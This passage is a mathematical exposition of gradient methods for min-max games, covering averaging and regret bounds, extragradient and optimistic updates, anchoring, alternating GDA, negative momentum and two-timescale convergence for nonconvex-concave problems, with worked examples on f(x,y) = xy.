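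For f(x,y) = xy on [−1, 1]², the diameter is D = 2√2 and the gradient norm is at most G = √2. The bound is 4/√T, so after 10,000 steps with η = 0.02 the average has a duality gap of at most 0.04.

Suppose play starts at (1, 0). The pair then goes around the origin about once every 314 steps, on a path close to the unit circle that touches all four sides of the square. Its gap, |x| + |y|, moves between 1 and about 1.4. The gap never drops below 1 because a step inside the square increases the distance from the origin, while a step that ends in a projection leaves x or y at 1 or −1. After 32 loops, the last pair is no better than the first, but the average of all the pairs has a gap of about 0.01.

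The saddle point is at the centre of this square, but the average can converge to the saddle point without that symmetry. In Orabona's example, the payoff is (x − 5)(y − 5), both players choose from [−10, 10], and play starts at (0, 0) with step sizes 1/√t. The average converges to the saddle point (5, 5), while the iterates never converge.

### Where the argument comes from

Game theorists were averaging play before the term "regret" was introduced. In 1949 George Brown proposed what is now called fictitious play, in which each player chooses its best single action against the opponent's average play so far. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the values guaranteed by the two players' averages converge to v* in every finite zero-sum game.

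Robinson's proof implies a slow rate, which *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) gives as T^(−1/(2n−2)) when each player has n actions. With ten actions, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times as many rounds, whereas halving DG/√T takes four times as many. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play also achieves 1/√T. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, though it depends on an adversarial rule for breaking ties.

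The idea of regret also seems to have come from game theory, though by way of statistics. Orabona traces it to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, which based statistical decisions on two-player zero-sum games. Savage disliked the word because it seemed "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and designed a randomised algorithm whose average regret vanishes. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, then used an algorithm that multiplies down the weight of each action according to its loss. With n actions and losses between 0 and 1, its average regret is at most

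√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.038. Freund and Schapire used the result to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem and to solve games approximately.

Optimisation researchers reached the same rate by a different method. In the late 1970s, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin combined long steps with averaging for convex-concave problems and proved an error of order 1/√T. Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Subgradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems*, later estimated the error after each iteration, motivated by decentralised network protocols.

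Regret can be low even when players take large steps. Lazarsfeld and colleagues study weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with three or more actions, in which both players use the same algorithm and start from the same strategy. They prove that gradient descent with a large enough constant step size has regret of order √T from almost every such start. Earlier work showed that constant steps drive play away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, so the average strategies can improve quickly while the current ones get worse.

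### Average, best and last iterate

A convergence proof may bound the gap at the average of the iterates, the best iterate or the last iterate. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) also considers an iterate drawn at random from the run, whose expected gap is the mean of all the gaps. The run on the square shows how much these gaps can differ.

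| Guarantee | What it bounds | Value for xy after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average iterate | Gap at (x̄, ȳ) | About 0.01 |
| Best iterate | Smallest gap at any point visited | 1 |
| Random iterate | Mean of the gaps at all points visited | About 1.3 |
| Last iterate | Gap at the final point | Between 1 and about 1.4 |

The average can do well while every iterate does badly because regret allows only one fixed comparison. Total regret and the sum of the gaps differ in where the maximum and minimum go:

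Rₓ + Rᵧ = max_y Σ f(xₜ,y) − min_x Σ f(x,yₜ)
Sum of gaps = Σ max_y f(xₜ,y) − Σ min_x f(x,yₜ)

For xy on the square, the first line is |Σxₜ| + |Σyₜ| and the second is Σ(|xₜ| + |yₜ|). As play goes around, positive and negative values cancel in the first but not in the second. Cai and colleagues identify the sum of the gaps with dynamic regret, which compares each move with the best reply in that round. Low dynamic regret would imply a good average, since the gap in a convex-concave game is a convex function of the pair (x, y), but low ordinary regret does not imply low dynamic regret.

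If the gap at the last iterate tends to zero, so does the mean of the gaps, and the smallest gap never exceeds the mean. But a bound on the best iterate may not control the others. Cai and colleagues show this for optimistic multiplicative weights, a modified version of Freund and Schapire's algorithm, in games with two actions per player and an equilibrium in which both players use both actions. The best iterate has a bound of order T^(−1/6) that covers all such games. No bound covering all of them can shrink faster than about 1/log T for the random iterate, or tend to zero for the last iterate. In the hard games, the gap is large for a long block of consecutive rounds, even though play comes close to equilibrium at some other round. The last iterate still converges in each fixed game, but the time it needs can be arbitrarily long, depending on the game.

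To use a best-iterate guarantee, the trainer has to find the best iterate. This is easy if the payoff is a matrix, because computing the gap only requires the largest entry of one vector and the smallest entry of another. With neural networks, computing the gap for each iterate requires training two new opponents.

The average can also be much worse than the last iterate. In the earlier game xy − y²/2, simultaneous GDA from (1, −1) with η = 0.1 comes within 10⁻²⁰ of the saddle point after 1,000 steps. The average is still at about (0.02, 0.01), because it gives the distant early points the same weight as the later ones. Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb observe in *Increasing Iterate Averaging for Solving Saddle-Point Problems* that iterates often converge much faster than their uniform average in practice, and they give more weight to later points.

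### When the average is not a usable solution

For neural networks, (x̄, ȳ) is an average of weights, and Shugart and Altschuler call the results "nonsensical models". The telescoping sum still holds for such payoffs, but the two steps that use convexity do not. For the payoff (x − y)² on [0, 1], suppose the maximiser has spent half its time at 0 and half at 1. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability would guarantee it an expected payoff of 1/4, but playing the average, 1/2, guarantees only 0, since the minimiser can also play 1/2.

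Keeping all the saved models and drawing one at random removes the need for convexity when averaging, because the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities. The gap between what the two players' mixtures guarantee is then exactly (Rₓ + Rᵧ)/T for any payoff f. However, gradient steps on a non-convex loss cannot guarantee that the regrets Rₓ and Rᵧ are small. A minimiser stuck in a poor local minimum can accumulate regret in proportion to T.

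Mixtures also take a lot of storage, since a run of 10,000 steps produces 10,000 models. Keeping a random sample takes less space but is less accurate. The mean of 100 points drawn from the loop on the square is typically about 0.1 from the saddle point. The guarantee also assumes that the opponent commits before the draw. An attacker who knows which model was drawn faces a single iterate, and on the square every iterate has a gap of at least 1.

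Averaging the models' outputs avoids the random draw. This works if the payoff is convex in the minimiser's outputs, as squared error is, because the loss of the average output is then at most the average loss. Boosting, which Freund and Schapire derive from a repeated game, similarly combines the predictions of many weak classifiers instead of their parameters. However, averaging outputs requires running every saved model on each query. Training one new network to imitate the combined output would reduce this computation, but the bound does not cover the imitation error.

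*ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2019) contrasts the classical theory of averaged iterates with GAN practice, which usually relies on the last iterate or an exponential average. An exponential average gradually discounts old weights, so it cancels a cycle only if it averages over a period that is long compared with the cycle. On the square with η = 0.02, an average that keeps 98% of its old value at each step stays about 0.7 from the saddle point. Keeping 99.9% reduces the distance to about 0.05, but running the algorithm longer does not reduce it further.

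The remaining option is to change the update so that the last iterate converges. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), research has gradually shifted towards such guarantees, although the best attainable rate is not fully understood even for bilinear games. Optimistic and extragradient updates have last-iterate guarantees in convex-concave games, so they do not need averaging there. These guarantees still require convexity and concavity, and the attracting cycles that Hsieh and colleagues found can trap modified updates too.

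## Modified updates that make steady progress in convex-concave games

Averaging produces a good answer from points that individually get no better. To make the current point itself improve, researchers usually change the update, and to prove that it improves they need a suitable measure. The distance to a saddle point z* is the natural first choice. With F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) as before, a simultaneous step z′ = z − ηF(z) gives

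‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z)‖².

As shown earlier, the inner product is never negative in a convex-concave game, but for xy it is always zero, so the last term drives play away from the equilibrium. A better update has to cancel or outweigh that term.

### The extragradient step

Suppose the players could use the gradients at the point where the step ends, so that z′ = z − ηF(z′). Then z = z′ + ηF(z′), and

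‖z − z*‖² = ‖z′ − z*‖² + 2η⟨F(z′), z′ − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z′)‖².

Both extra terms are now on the same side as the old distance, so the distance shrinks at every step, whatever the step size. But this implicit step requires solving an equation for z′.

In 1976 Galina Korpelevich proposed the extragradient method, which replaces the unknown endpoint with a guess. Both players take a trial step and compute their gradients there. They then go back to where they started and take the real step with the new gradients:

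z̃ = z − ηF(z)
z′ = z − ηF(z̃)

In a convex-concave game, ⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z*⟩ ≥ 0. Since z − z̃ = ηF(z), it follows that ⟨F(z̃), z − z*⟩ ≥ η⟨F(z̃), F(z)⟩. Putting this into the expansion of ‖z′ − z*‖² and completing the square gives

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η²‖F(z)‖² + η²‖F(z̃) − F(z)‖².

The trial step has length η‖F(z)‖, so if f is ℓ-smooth, F changes by at most ℓη‖F(z)‖ along it. Hence

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η²(1 − η²ℓ²)‖F(z)‖².

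For any η below 1/ℓ, the distance falls at every step until the gradients are zero.

For xy, ℓ is 1 and ‖F(z)‖ equals the distance to the origin, so the bound is exact and each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.5 this factor is 0.8125, compared with 0.8 for the implicit step and 1.25 for simultaneous GDA. The table shows the extragradient method starting from (1, 0) on the square [−1, 1]², which the path never leaves.

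| Step | x | y | Squared distance | Payoff | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.813 | 0.375 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.234 | 1.063 |
| 3 | −0.141 | 0.719 | 0.536 | −0.101 | 0.859 |
| 4 | −0.465 | 0.469 | 0.436 | −0.218 | 0.934 |
| 5 | −0.583 | 0.119 | 0.354 | −0.069 | 0.702 |
| 6 | −0.497 | −0.202 | 0.288 | 0.100 | 0.699 |

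The payoff still oscillates, and the duality gap rises at steps 1 and 4. The outer value |x| more than quadruples between steps 3 and 5. The guarantee of steady progress therefore covers only the distance, which a trainer can't observe.

It does have an observable consequence. Adding up the inequality over T steps makes the distances cancel, and with η = 1/(2ℓ) this leaves at least one iterate with

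‖F(zₜ)‖² ≤ (16/3)ℓ²‖z₀ − z*‖²/T.

This best iterate is easy to identify during the run, and its gradient norm is at most of order 1/√T, the same rate as the earlier bound on the average's duality gap. Shugart and Altschuler report that later work extended the 1/T rate to the last iterate, at first only for payoffs whose second derivatives also change smoothly.

### The optimistic method

Each extragradient step costs two gradients per player. The optimistic method, which Popov published in 1980, costs one, because it reuses the gradient from the previous step:

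zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηF(zₜ) − η(F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁))

The bracket measures how much the gradient has just changed, and adding it amounts to predicting the same change again. The update is an extragradient method in disguise. Let the trial step use the last gradient computed instead of a fresh one:

z̃ₜ = zₜ − ηF(z̃ₜ₋₁)
zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηF(z̃ₜ)

Eliminating the points zₜ leaves z̃ₜ₊₁ = z̃ₜ − 2ηF(z̃ₜ) + ηF(z̃ₜ₋₁), which is the optimistic update applied to the trial points.

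For xy with η = 0.1, the optimistic method multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by about 0.9899 per step in the long run, and the extragradient method by 0.9901. The optimistic method uses half as many gradients, but its distance to the saddle point need not fall at every step. From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the squared distance goes 1, 1.25, 1.25, 1.06, 0.81, 0.58. The distance from the saddle point to the shifted point zₜ + ηF(zₜ₋₁) is steadier, and its square falls from 1.25 to 1, 0.81, 0.63 and 0.45 over the first four steps.

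Ryu, Yuan and Yin (2019), in *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Optimism and Anchoring*, explain the shift in continuous time. They give the ordinary gradient term a rate α and the correction a separate rate β. The shifted point ζ = z + βF(z) then moves with velocity −αF(z), so

½ · d/dt ‖ζ − z*‖² = −α⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ − αβ‖F(z)‖² ≤ −αβ‖F(z)‖².

An implicit step of size β from ζ would end exactly at z. The optimistic update therefore moves ζ along the gradient at the endpoint of an implicit step, without solving for that endpoint.

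For finite steps with α = 1/(8ℓ) and β = 2α, Ryu and colleagues prove that play converges to a saddle point and that the smallest squared gradient norm in T steps is at most 289ℓ²‖z₀ − z*‖²/T. In continuous time the gradient norm never increases, so a similar bound applies to the current point. They had no such guarantee for finite steps, so their rate covers only the best iterate. Later authors proved a 1/T rate for the last iterate with finite steps as well.

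### Noisy gradients and anchoring

Both methods gain only a term of order η² per step on xy, and noise costs a term of the same order. Suppose every gradient in the extragradient method carries independent noise with mean squared size s². The expected squared distance then settles at

s²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²).

Shrinking η does not bring the squared distance below s², so smaller steps alone do not give convergence. Suppose instead that the trial step has size β and the real step has a much smaller size α. Each update then shrinks the squared distance by a fraction of about 2αβ, while noise adds about α²s². If β is also small, the squared distance settles near αs²/(2β), which goes to zero as α/β does.

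Ryu and colleagues found a matching pattern when they ran the optimistic method on xy with Gaussian noise. Play did not converge when α and β shrank at the same rate, or when β was constant, because the noise in the latest gradient enters the iterate multiplied by β. It converged only when both shrank and α shrank faster. They leave open whether shrinking α and β this way works for convex-concave games in general.

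Ryu and colleagues prove that plain simultaneous GDA converges with probability 1, even with noise, if f is strictly convex in x for every y and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. f does not also need to be strictly concave in y. For example, when f = 0.2x² + xy, the distance to the origin stops shrinking only while x = 0, and play leaves that line immediately unless it is already at the origin.

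For payoffs without such curvature, Ryu and colleagues propose anchoring, which adds a fading pull towards the starting point:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηₜF(zₜ) + cₜ(z₀ − zₜ)

The pull toward (x₀, y₀) has the same effect as adding (cₜ/2ηₜ)(‖x − x₀‖² − ‖y − y₀‖²) to the payoff, which makes the game strongly convex-concave. Here ηₜ shrinks like 1/tᵖ, with p between 1/2 and 1, and cₜ shrinks like 1/t. Because the pull fades faster than the gradient steps, it does not keep play away from the solution. It still outweighs the outward drift, which is of order ηₜ² and fades even faster. Ryu and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges for convex-concave payoffs even with stochastic gradients, which they describe as the first such result without strict convexity or a similar assumption.

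In continuous time, anchoring reduces the squared gradient norm at a rate of 1/t², compared with 1/t for optimism, but an early finite-step version of anchoring loses this advantage. According to Shugart and Altschuler, later methods that combine anchoring with extragradient or optimistic steps reach 1/T² with exact gradients, and no first-order method has a better worst-case rate.

### Taking turns

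Alternating GDA needs no extra gradients, trial points or memory. On xy, the updates are x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx′. Substituting the second and then the first gives

x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ = x′² + yy′ = y² + x′(x′ + ηy) = y² + xx′ = x² + y² − ηxy.

Play therefore conserves x² + y² − ηxy. For η below 2, the pair (x, y) stays on an ellipse around the origin and neither converges nor diverges. From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the squared distance from the origin stays between 0.8 and 1.33.

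Alternation thus removes the outward drift but adds no inward pull. If the players' own curvature provides that pull, removing the drift makes convergence much faster. Consider the earlier game 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², where μ = 0.1. A simultaneous step multiplies areas by (1 − ημ)² + η². An alternating round consists of two half-steps that each change one coordinate, and it multiplies areas by (1 − ημ)², with no η² term. When the eigenvalues of the update are complex, as they are here, the squared distance to the equilibrium changes by this same factor per round in the long run. The factor for simultaneous GDA is about 0.99 at best, whereas alternating GDA with η = 0.5 has a factor of 0.9025.

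*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, close to the saddle point of a strongly convex-concave game, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows like κ when the players alternate updates and like κ² when they update simultaneously. Alternating updates can use a step size of 1/(2ℓ), rather than one of order μ/ℓ².

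Lee and colleagues prove that alternating updates also help when play starts far from the solution. Their bound on the number of steps for alternating GDA grows like κ^1.5 when the players' own curvature and their interaction are of comparable strength, and they show that simultaneous GDA cannot do better than κ². Their potential adds the scaled squared distances from the solution at (xₜ, yₜ) and at (xₜ₊₁, yₜ), where only x has been updated, then subtracts a multiple of ‖∇ₓf‖². The local result of order κ steps treats the game as quadratic, and they suspect that some non-quadratic game needs more.

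They also measured the difference on quadratic games with 100 parameters per player. In one setting with κ = 100, simultaneous GDA used about 104,000 gradient computations on average, alternating GDA used 568, the extragradient method used 309, and their own method, Alex-GDA, used 139. In Alex-GDA, each player responds to a point beyond the one its opponent has just reached. Two parameters set how far beyond, and the method can converge on xy whenever their sum exceeds 2. Alternating GDA is the boundary case, where the sum is exactly 2.

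With constraints, the energy is not always conserved. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix games in which each player chooses a probability distribution over actions. It tracks the energy ‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² − ηyᵀAx, where A is the payoff matrix. In its rock-paper-scissors run, the energy dropped when play hit the boundary and stayed constant once play cycled in the interior.

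The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability and a step size η no larger than the smallest of these probabilities divided by ‖A‖, the largest singular value of A. Under these conditions, the error added by the projections is at most the drop in energy, and the duality gap of the average iterate after T steps is at most (9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT). For rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 0 and ±1, the largest allowed η is about 0.19, which gives a bound of about 54/T. After 10,000 steps the bound is 0.0054, compared with 0.04 from the general bound DG/√T for simultaneous play.

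If some actions have zero probability in every equilibrium, the energy can rise, and the proof no longer covers every starting point. Nan and colleagues still obtain a 1/T rate with any η up to 1/(2‖A‖), but only for play that starts within some game-dependent distance of an equilibrium. They also computed worst cases numerically for runs of 5 to 50 steps, over all bilinear games on convex sets of bounded size, and the results again approached 1/T. All these guarantees are for the average, and the current strategies may keep cycling.

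### Progress every second step

In the schedule from Shugart and Altschuler described earlier, the players' step sizes have opposite signs and swap them after each step. For f(x,y) = σxy and step sizes of magnitude h, one pair of steps gives:

x′ = x − hσy, y′ = y − hσx
x″ = x′ + hσy′ = (1 − h²σ²)x, y″ = y′ + hσx′ = (1 − h²σ²)y

The first step multiplies x + y by 1 − hσ and x − y by 1 + hσ, and the second step swaps these factors. Each step expands one direction, but together they shrink both by a factor of (1 − hσ)(1 + hσ) = 1 − h²σ². For a general bilinear game xᵀBy, the same calculation applies to each singular value σ of B.

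The schedule needs three unusual properties because an update on xy with step sizes α and β multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, the determinant given earlier.

- Some step sizes must be negative. Otherwise αβ is never negative, and areas never shrink.
- The players' step sizes must differ. If α = β, the factor is 1 + α², which is at least 1 even for negative steps.
- The step sizes must vary over time. With constant ones, the eigenvalues of the update are 1 ± √(−αβ), and at least one always has modulus 1 or more.

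Varying h between pairs speeds up convergence further. If the largest σ² is 100 times the smallest, the best constant h shrinks the distance by 2% per pair in the worst case, while the best varying schedule shrinks it by about 18%. No first-order method can guarantee faster convergence on bilinear games.

Equal forward and backward steps fail on some other convex-concave games, such as the one whose payoff is x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 beyond. Where the slope is constant, a forward step and an equal backward step cancel exactly, so play far from the minimum makes no progress. For general games, Shugart and Altschuler therefore use steps that add up to a net forward movement. In each pair of steps, a coin flip picks one player to step backward by h and then forward by h, while the other steps forward once and then waits. With h < 1/(3ℓ), the expected squared distance falls by at least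 (h²/2)(1 − 3ℓh)‖∇f‖² over the pair. They warn that rounding errors or noisy gradients may disrupt the cancellation between the steps.

### Negative momentum and potentials found by computer

Momentum adds a multiple of a player's last move to its next one. A positive multiple speeds up many one-player problems, but no positive multiple makes simultaneous GDA converge on xy. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) proves that alternating GDA with step size η = 1/(5ℓ) converges on every smooth convex-concave game with a saddle point if each player subtracts half of its last move from its next one. The mean squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 12‖z₀ − z*‖²/(η²T), so the smallest squared gradient norm over those steps is also within this bound.

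Neither the distance nor the gradient norm is the potential in this proof. For ℓ = 1, the maximiser's share of the potential is

120‖y − y*‖² + ‖∇ᵧf‖² + 40‖w‖² − 80⟨y − y*, w⟩ − 8⟨∇ᵧf, w⟩,

where w is the maximiser's last move. The minimiser's share has the same kinds of terms plus one more, and some of its coefficients differ. On xy, the first round moves play from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2). The squared distance rises from 1 to 1.04, but the potential falls from 121 to 119.4.

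A computer search helped find these coefficients. For any smooth convex-concave payoff, certain expressions in the iterates, gradients and payoff values are never negative. One example is the height of f above its tangent in x. If the drop in a candidate potential, minus the progress required for the proof, equals a non-negative combination of such expressions plus a sum of squares, then the potential falls for every payoff in the class. Finding suitable coefficients is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Shugart and colleagues simplified the solver's answer until they could verify it exactly, using nine of 72 available inequalities.

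Inequalities based only on the monotonicity of F were too weak for the proof, which also had to use convexity in x and concavity in y separately, at pairs such as (xₜ, yₜ₊₁) that never occur during play.

The table compares rates for unconstrained smooth games, ignoring constants. Shugart and Altschuler collect most of the rates, and the last row comes from Shugart and colleagues.

| Update | Gradients per player per step | Squared gradient norm after T steps, convex-concave | Growth of step count with κ, strongly convex-concave |
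|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | May not shrink | κ² |
| Alternating GDA | 1 | May not shrink | κ^1.5 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/T, last iterate | κ |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1/T, last iterate | κ |
| Extragradient with anchoring | 2 | 1/T², last iterate | – |
| Periodically negative step sizes | 1 | 1/T, best iterate | κ |
| Alternating with negative momentum | 1 | 1/T, best iterate | κ |

### Descending the gradient norm

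A trainer could also make both players minimise H(z) = ½‖∇f(z)‖², usually called the Hamiltonian. Both players then descend the same fixed function, so if H is smooth, the descent lemma applies and H falls at every step. The update z′ = z − γ∇²f(z)∇f(z) requires second derivatives, but automatic differentiation can compute the product without forming the full Hessian. For bilinear games, a pair of equal and opposite steps in Shugart and Altschuler's schedule is exactly one step of gradient descent on H with γ = h².

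Descent on H stalls wherever ∇²f∇f = 0, even if the gradient itself isn't zero. This happens in the convex-concave game whose payoff is linear beyond |x| = 1. In the linear region, H is constant at 1/2 and the update does not move, whereas ordinary gradient descent would move towards the minimum. Consensus optimisation combines descent on H with ordinary gradient steps, and has worked well for training GANs. Shugart and Altschuler show that their randomised schedule approximates it using only first derivatives. They also note that existing convergence proofs for consensus optimisation don't cover smooth convex-concave games in general.

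### Outside convex-concave games

Descent on H does not need convexity, but H does not distinguish saddle points from other stationary pairs. For the earlier game −x² + y² + 4xy, H equals 10(x² + y²), so descent on H leads straight to (0, 0), which is not a saddle point.

The distance argument for the extragradient method needs only ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 at the trial points, which can hold without convexity. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies harmonic games, which may have more than two players and whose fields need not be monotone. In these games, the weighted changes in loss from all single-player deviations sum to zero at every combination of actions. With suitable weights, the field is always perpendicular to the direction of an equilibrium, as it is for xy.

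The players in their analysis use "follow the regularised leader", choosing the strategy that minimises past losses plus a penalty that keeps it away from the boundary. The continuous-time version conserves an energy, and implicit steps reduce it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the optimistic and extragradient versions stay close enough to the implicit step to reduce the energy too. Under a mild condition on the game, both versions' last iterates approach an equilibrium at an exponential rate proportional to η². Without either modification, play moves away from equilibrium in harmonic games where players interact only in pairs.

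The argument fails once the inner product can be negative. Hsieh and colleagues used the game xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4) to build an attracting cycle. In this game, ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −ε(y² − y⁴), which is negative when 0 < |y| < 1. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, extragradient play moves away from the origin, and a rough averaging calculation suggests that it settles on a cycle of radius about 0.8. With η = 0.5, play that starts near the origin converges to it, even though the origin is not a saddle point.

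The proofs for alternating GDA and negative momentum do not apply either, since they rely on bilinear structure or on convexity and concavity. Alternation has still worked well in GAN training, where none of these assumptions holds. Lee and colleagues trained GANs with simultaneous and alternating versions of Adam, a widely used gradient method. On images of bedrooms, alternation lowered the FID score from 131 to 9.0, where lower is better, and extrapolating as in Alex-GDA lowered it further to 6.3. Zhang and colleagues also found that alternation sped up GAN training greatly, and that optimism helped only when the players moved simultaneously.

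## Bounding the outer value when the inner player lags behind

The proofs for extragradient and optimistic play require a direction of play that never points away from a saddle point. If f is not convex in x, that condition can fail, and there may be no saddle point. The minimiser can still look for an x at which Φ is nearly stationary, the usual goal when minimising a non-convex loss. Simultaneous play then amounts to gradient descent on Φ with an inexact gradient. Φ may rise at some steps, but a convergence proof only needs to bound the sum of the rises.

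Suppose f is ℓ-smooth and μ-strongly concave in y, the maximiser chooses y from a convex set of diameter D, and Φ never falls below some value Φ*. Let Δ = Φ(x₀) − Φ* be the initial excess and δₜ = ‖yₜ − y*(xₜ)‖² the squared tracking error.

### Adding up the steps

The gradient error is at most ℓ times the tracking error. For ηₓ ≤ 1/(ℓ(1 + κ)), the one-step inequality for Φ therefore gives

Φ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(xₜ) − (ηₓ/2)‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² + (ηₓℓ²/2)δₜ.

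Adding this up over T steps cancels the intermediate values of Φ and leaves

Σ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/ηₓ + ℓ²Σδₜ.

Without the last term, this is the one-player result. To recover that result, the tracking error has to shrink along with the gradient of Φ. Keeping the error below a constant is not enough, because if ℓ = 1 and δₜ stayed at 0.01, the inequality would allow ‖∇Φ‖ to stay near 0.1 forever.

### The tracking recursion

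In each round, y moves towards its best reply, but that best reply also shifts because x moves. Lin and colleagues set the maximiser's step size to ηᵧ = 1/ℓ, bound the two effects separately, and then combine the bounds.

With x held at xₜ, the maximiser takes one gradient step on a strongly concave function, which gives

‖yₜ₊₁ − y*(xₜ)‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)δₜ.

The best reply moves at most κ times as far as x:

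‖y*(xₜ₊₁) − y*(xₜ)‖ ≤ κ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖.

To combine the two, use the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ (1 + c)‖a‖² + (1 + 1/c)‖b‖², which holds for any c > 0. Choosing c = 1/(2(κ − 1)) gives up half of the contraction:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ))δₜ + 2κ³‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖².

Two of the three factors of κ in the last term come from the movement of the best reply, and the third comes from 1 + 1/c. The minimiser moves along ∇ₓf, which differs from ∇Φ by at most ℓ times the tracking error, so

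‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖² ≤ 2ηₓ²‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² + 2ηₓ²ℓ²δₜ.

Substituting this gives the tracking recursion:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³ℓ²ηₓ²)δₜ + 4κ³ηₓ²‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖².

### Where the κ² comes from

The tracking error contracts only if the bracket in the recursion is below 1. Allowing the minimiser's movement to use up half of the remaining contraction means requiring 4κ³ℓ²ηₓ² ≤ 1/(4κ), which is the same as

ηₓ ≤ 1/(4κ²ℓ).

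The bracket is then at most 1 − 1/(4κ), and adding up the recursion over the run gives

Σδₜ ≤ 4κδ₀ + 16κ⁴ηₓ²Σ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖².

Putting this into the sum for Φ gives

Σ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/ηₓ + 4κℓ²δ₀ + 16κ⁴ℓ²ηₓ²Σ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖².

The same sum now appears on both sides, so the inequality bounds it only if its coefficient on the right is below 1, which again requires ηₓ < 1/(4κ²ℓ).

A rough calculation explains both conditions. In one step, x moves by about ηₓ‖∇Φ‖, so the best reply moves by up to κηₓ‖∇Φ‖. The maximiser needs about κ steps to close a gap, so the lag builds up to about κ²ηₓ‖∇Φ‖. This lag causes a gradient error of up to ℓκ²ηₓ‖∇Φ‖, which is smaller than the true gradient only if ηₓ is below about 1/(κ²ℓ).

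With ηₓ = 1/(8κ²ℓ), the coefficient is 1/4, and moving that term to the left gives

Σ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² ≤ (64/3)κ²ℓΔ + (16/3)κℓ²δ₀.

The right-hand side does not grow with T. Since δ₀ is at most D², a number of steps of order

(κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²D²)/ε²

is enough to visit an x with ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε. This is the O(κ²ε⁻²) bound that Lin and colleagues prove, with the slightly smaller step size ηₓ = 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ). Their timescale ratio is therefore 16(κ + 1)², or 1,936 at κ = 10.

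For example, if κ = 10, ℓ = Δ = δ₀ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound above gives about 219,000 steps. Exact gradient descent on Φ would need at most 2,200, but each step would require the exact best reply.

The same sums limit how much Φ can rise. Each rise is at most (ηₓℓ²/2)δₜ, so with ηₓ = 1/(8κ²ℓ) all the rises together add up to at most

(Δ + μδ₀)/3,

however long the run is. Φ can therefore never end up more than this amount above its starting value.

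### What the bound covers

The bound applies to some x visited during play, not necessarily the last one. To choose an output, Lin and colleagues draw one of the visited points at random, since its expected squared gradient norm equals the mean over the run. They note that, in practice, people usually stop training when the learning curve levels off. With exact gradients, the sum of the squared gradient norms is finite, so the norm converges to zero, but the bound does not give a time after which it stays small.

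A stationary point x also need not be optimal. Since Φ may be non-convex, x could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point of Φ, as in one-player training.

The theorem gives no guarantee for y, which Lin and colleagues note may still change substantially when x is close to stationary. However, the derivation above bounds the sum of the tracking errors, so under strong concavity y is close to its best reply on average. For convex-concave games in which both players matter, they suggest running the algorithm twice, once with a slow minimiser and once with a slow maximiser. Each run gives one player's strategy in an approximate equilibrium.

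When gradients are noisy, controlling the inner player's lag requires more samples. Suppose each gradient is an average over M samples, each with variance σ². At every step, the noise adds about σ²/(ℓ²M) to the squared tracking error, while the contraction removes only a fraction of order 1/κ, so the error from noise builds up to order κσ²/(ℓ²M). Keeping the resulting squared gradient error below ε² requires batches of order κσ²/ε², which raises the total to O(κ³ε⁻⁴) sampled gradients.

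### A potential that does fall

The same trade-off can be written as a single quantity that falls at every step. Define

V(x,y) = Φ(x) − Φ* + λ(Φ(x) − f(x,y)).

The first part, Φ(x) − Φ*, is how far the outer value is above Φ*. The second part contains the inner gap Φ(x) − f(x,y), which is how much the maximiser could still gain against the current x. If Φ* is the minimum of Φ, V is zero exactly when x minimises Φ and y is a best reply to x.

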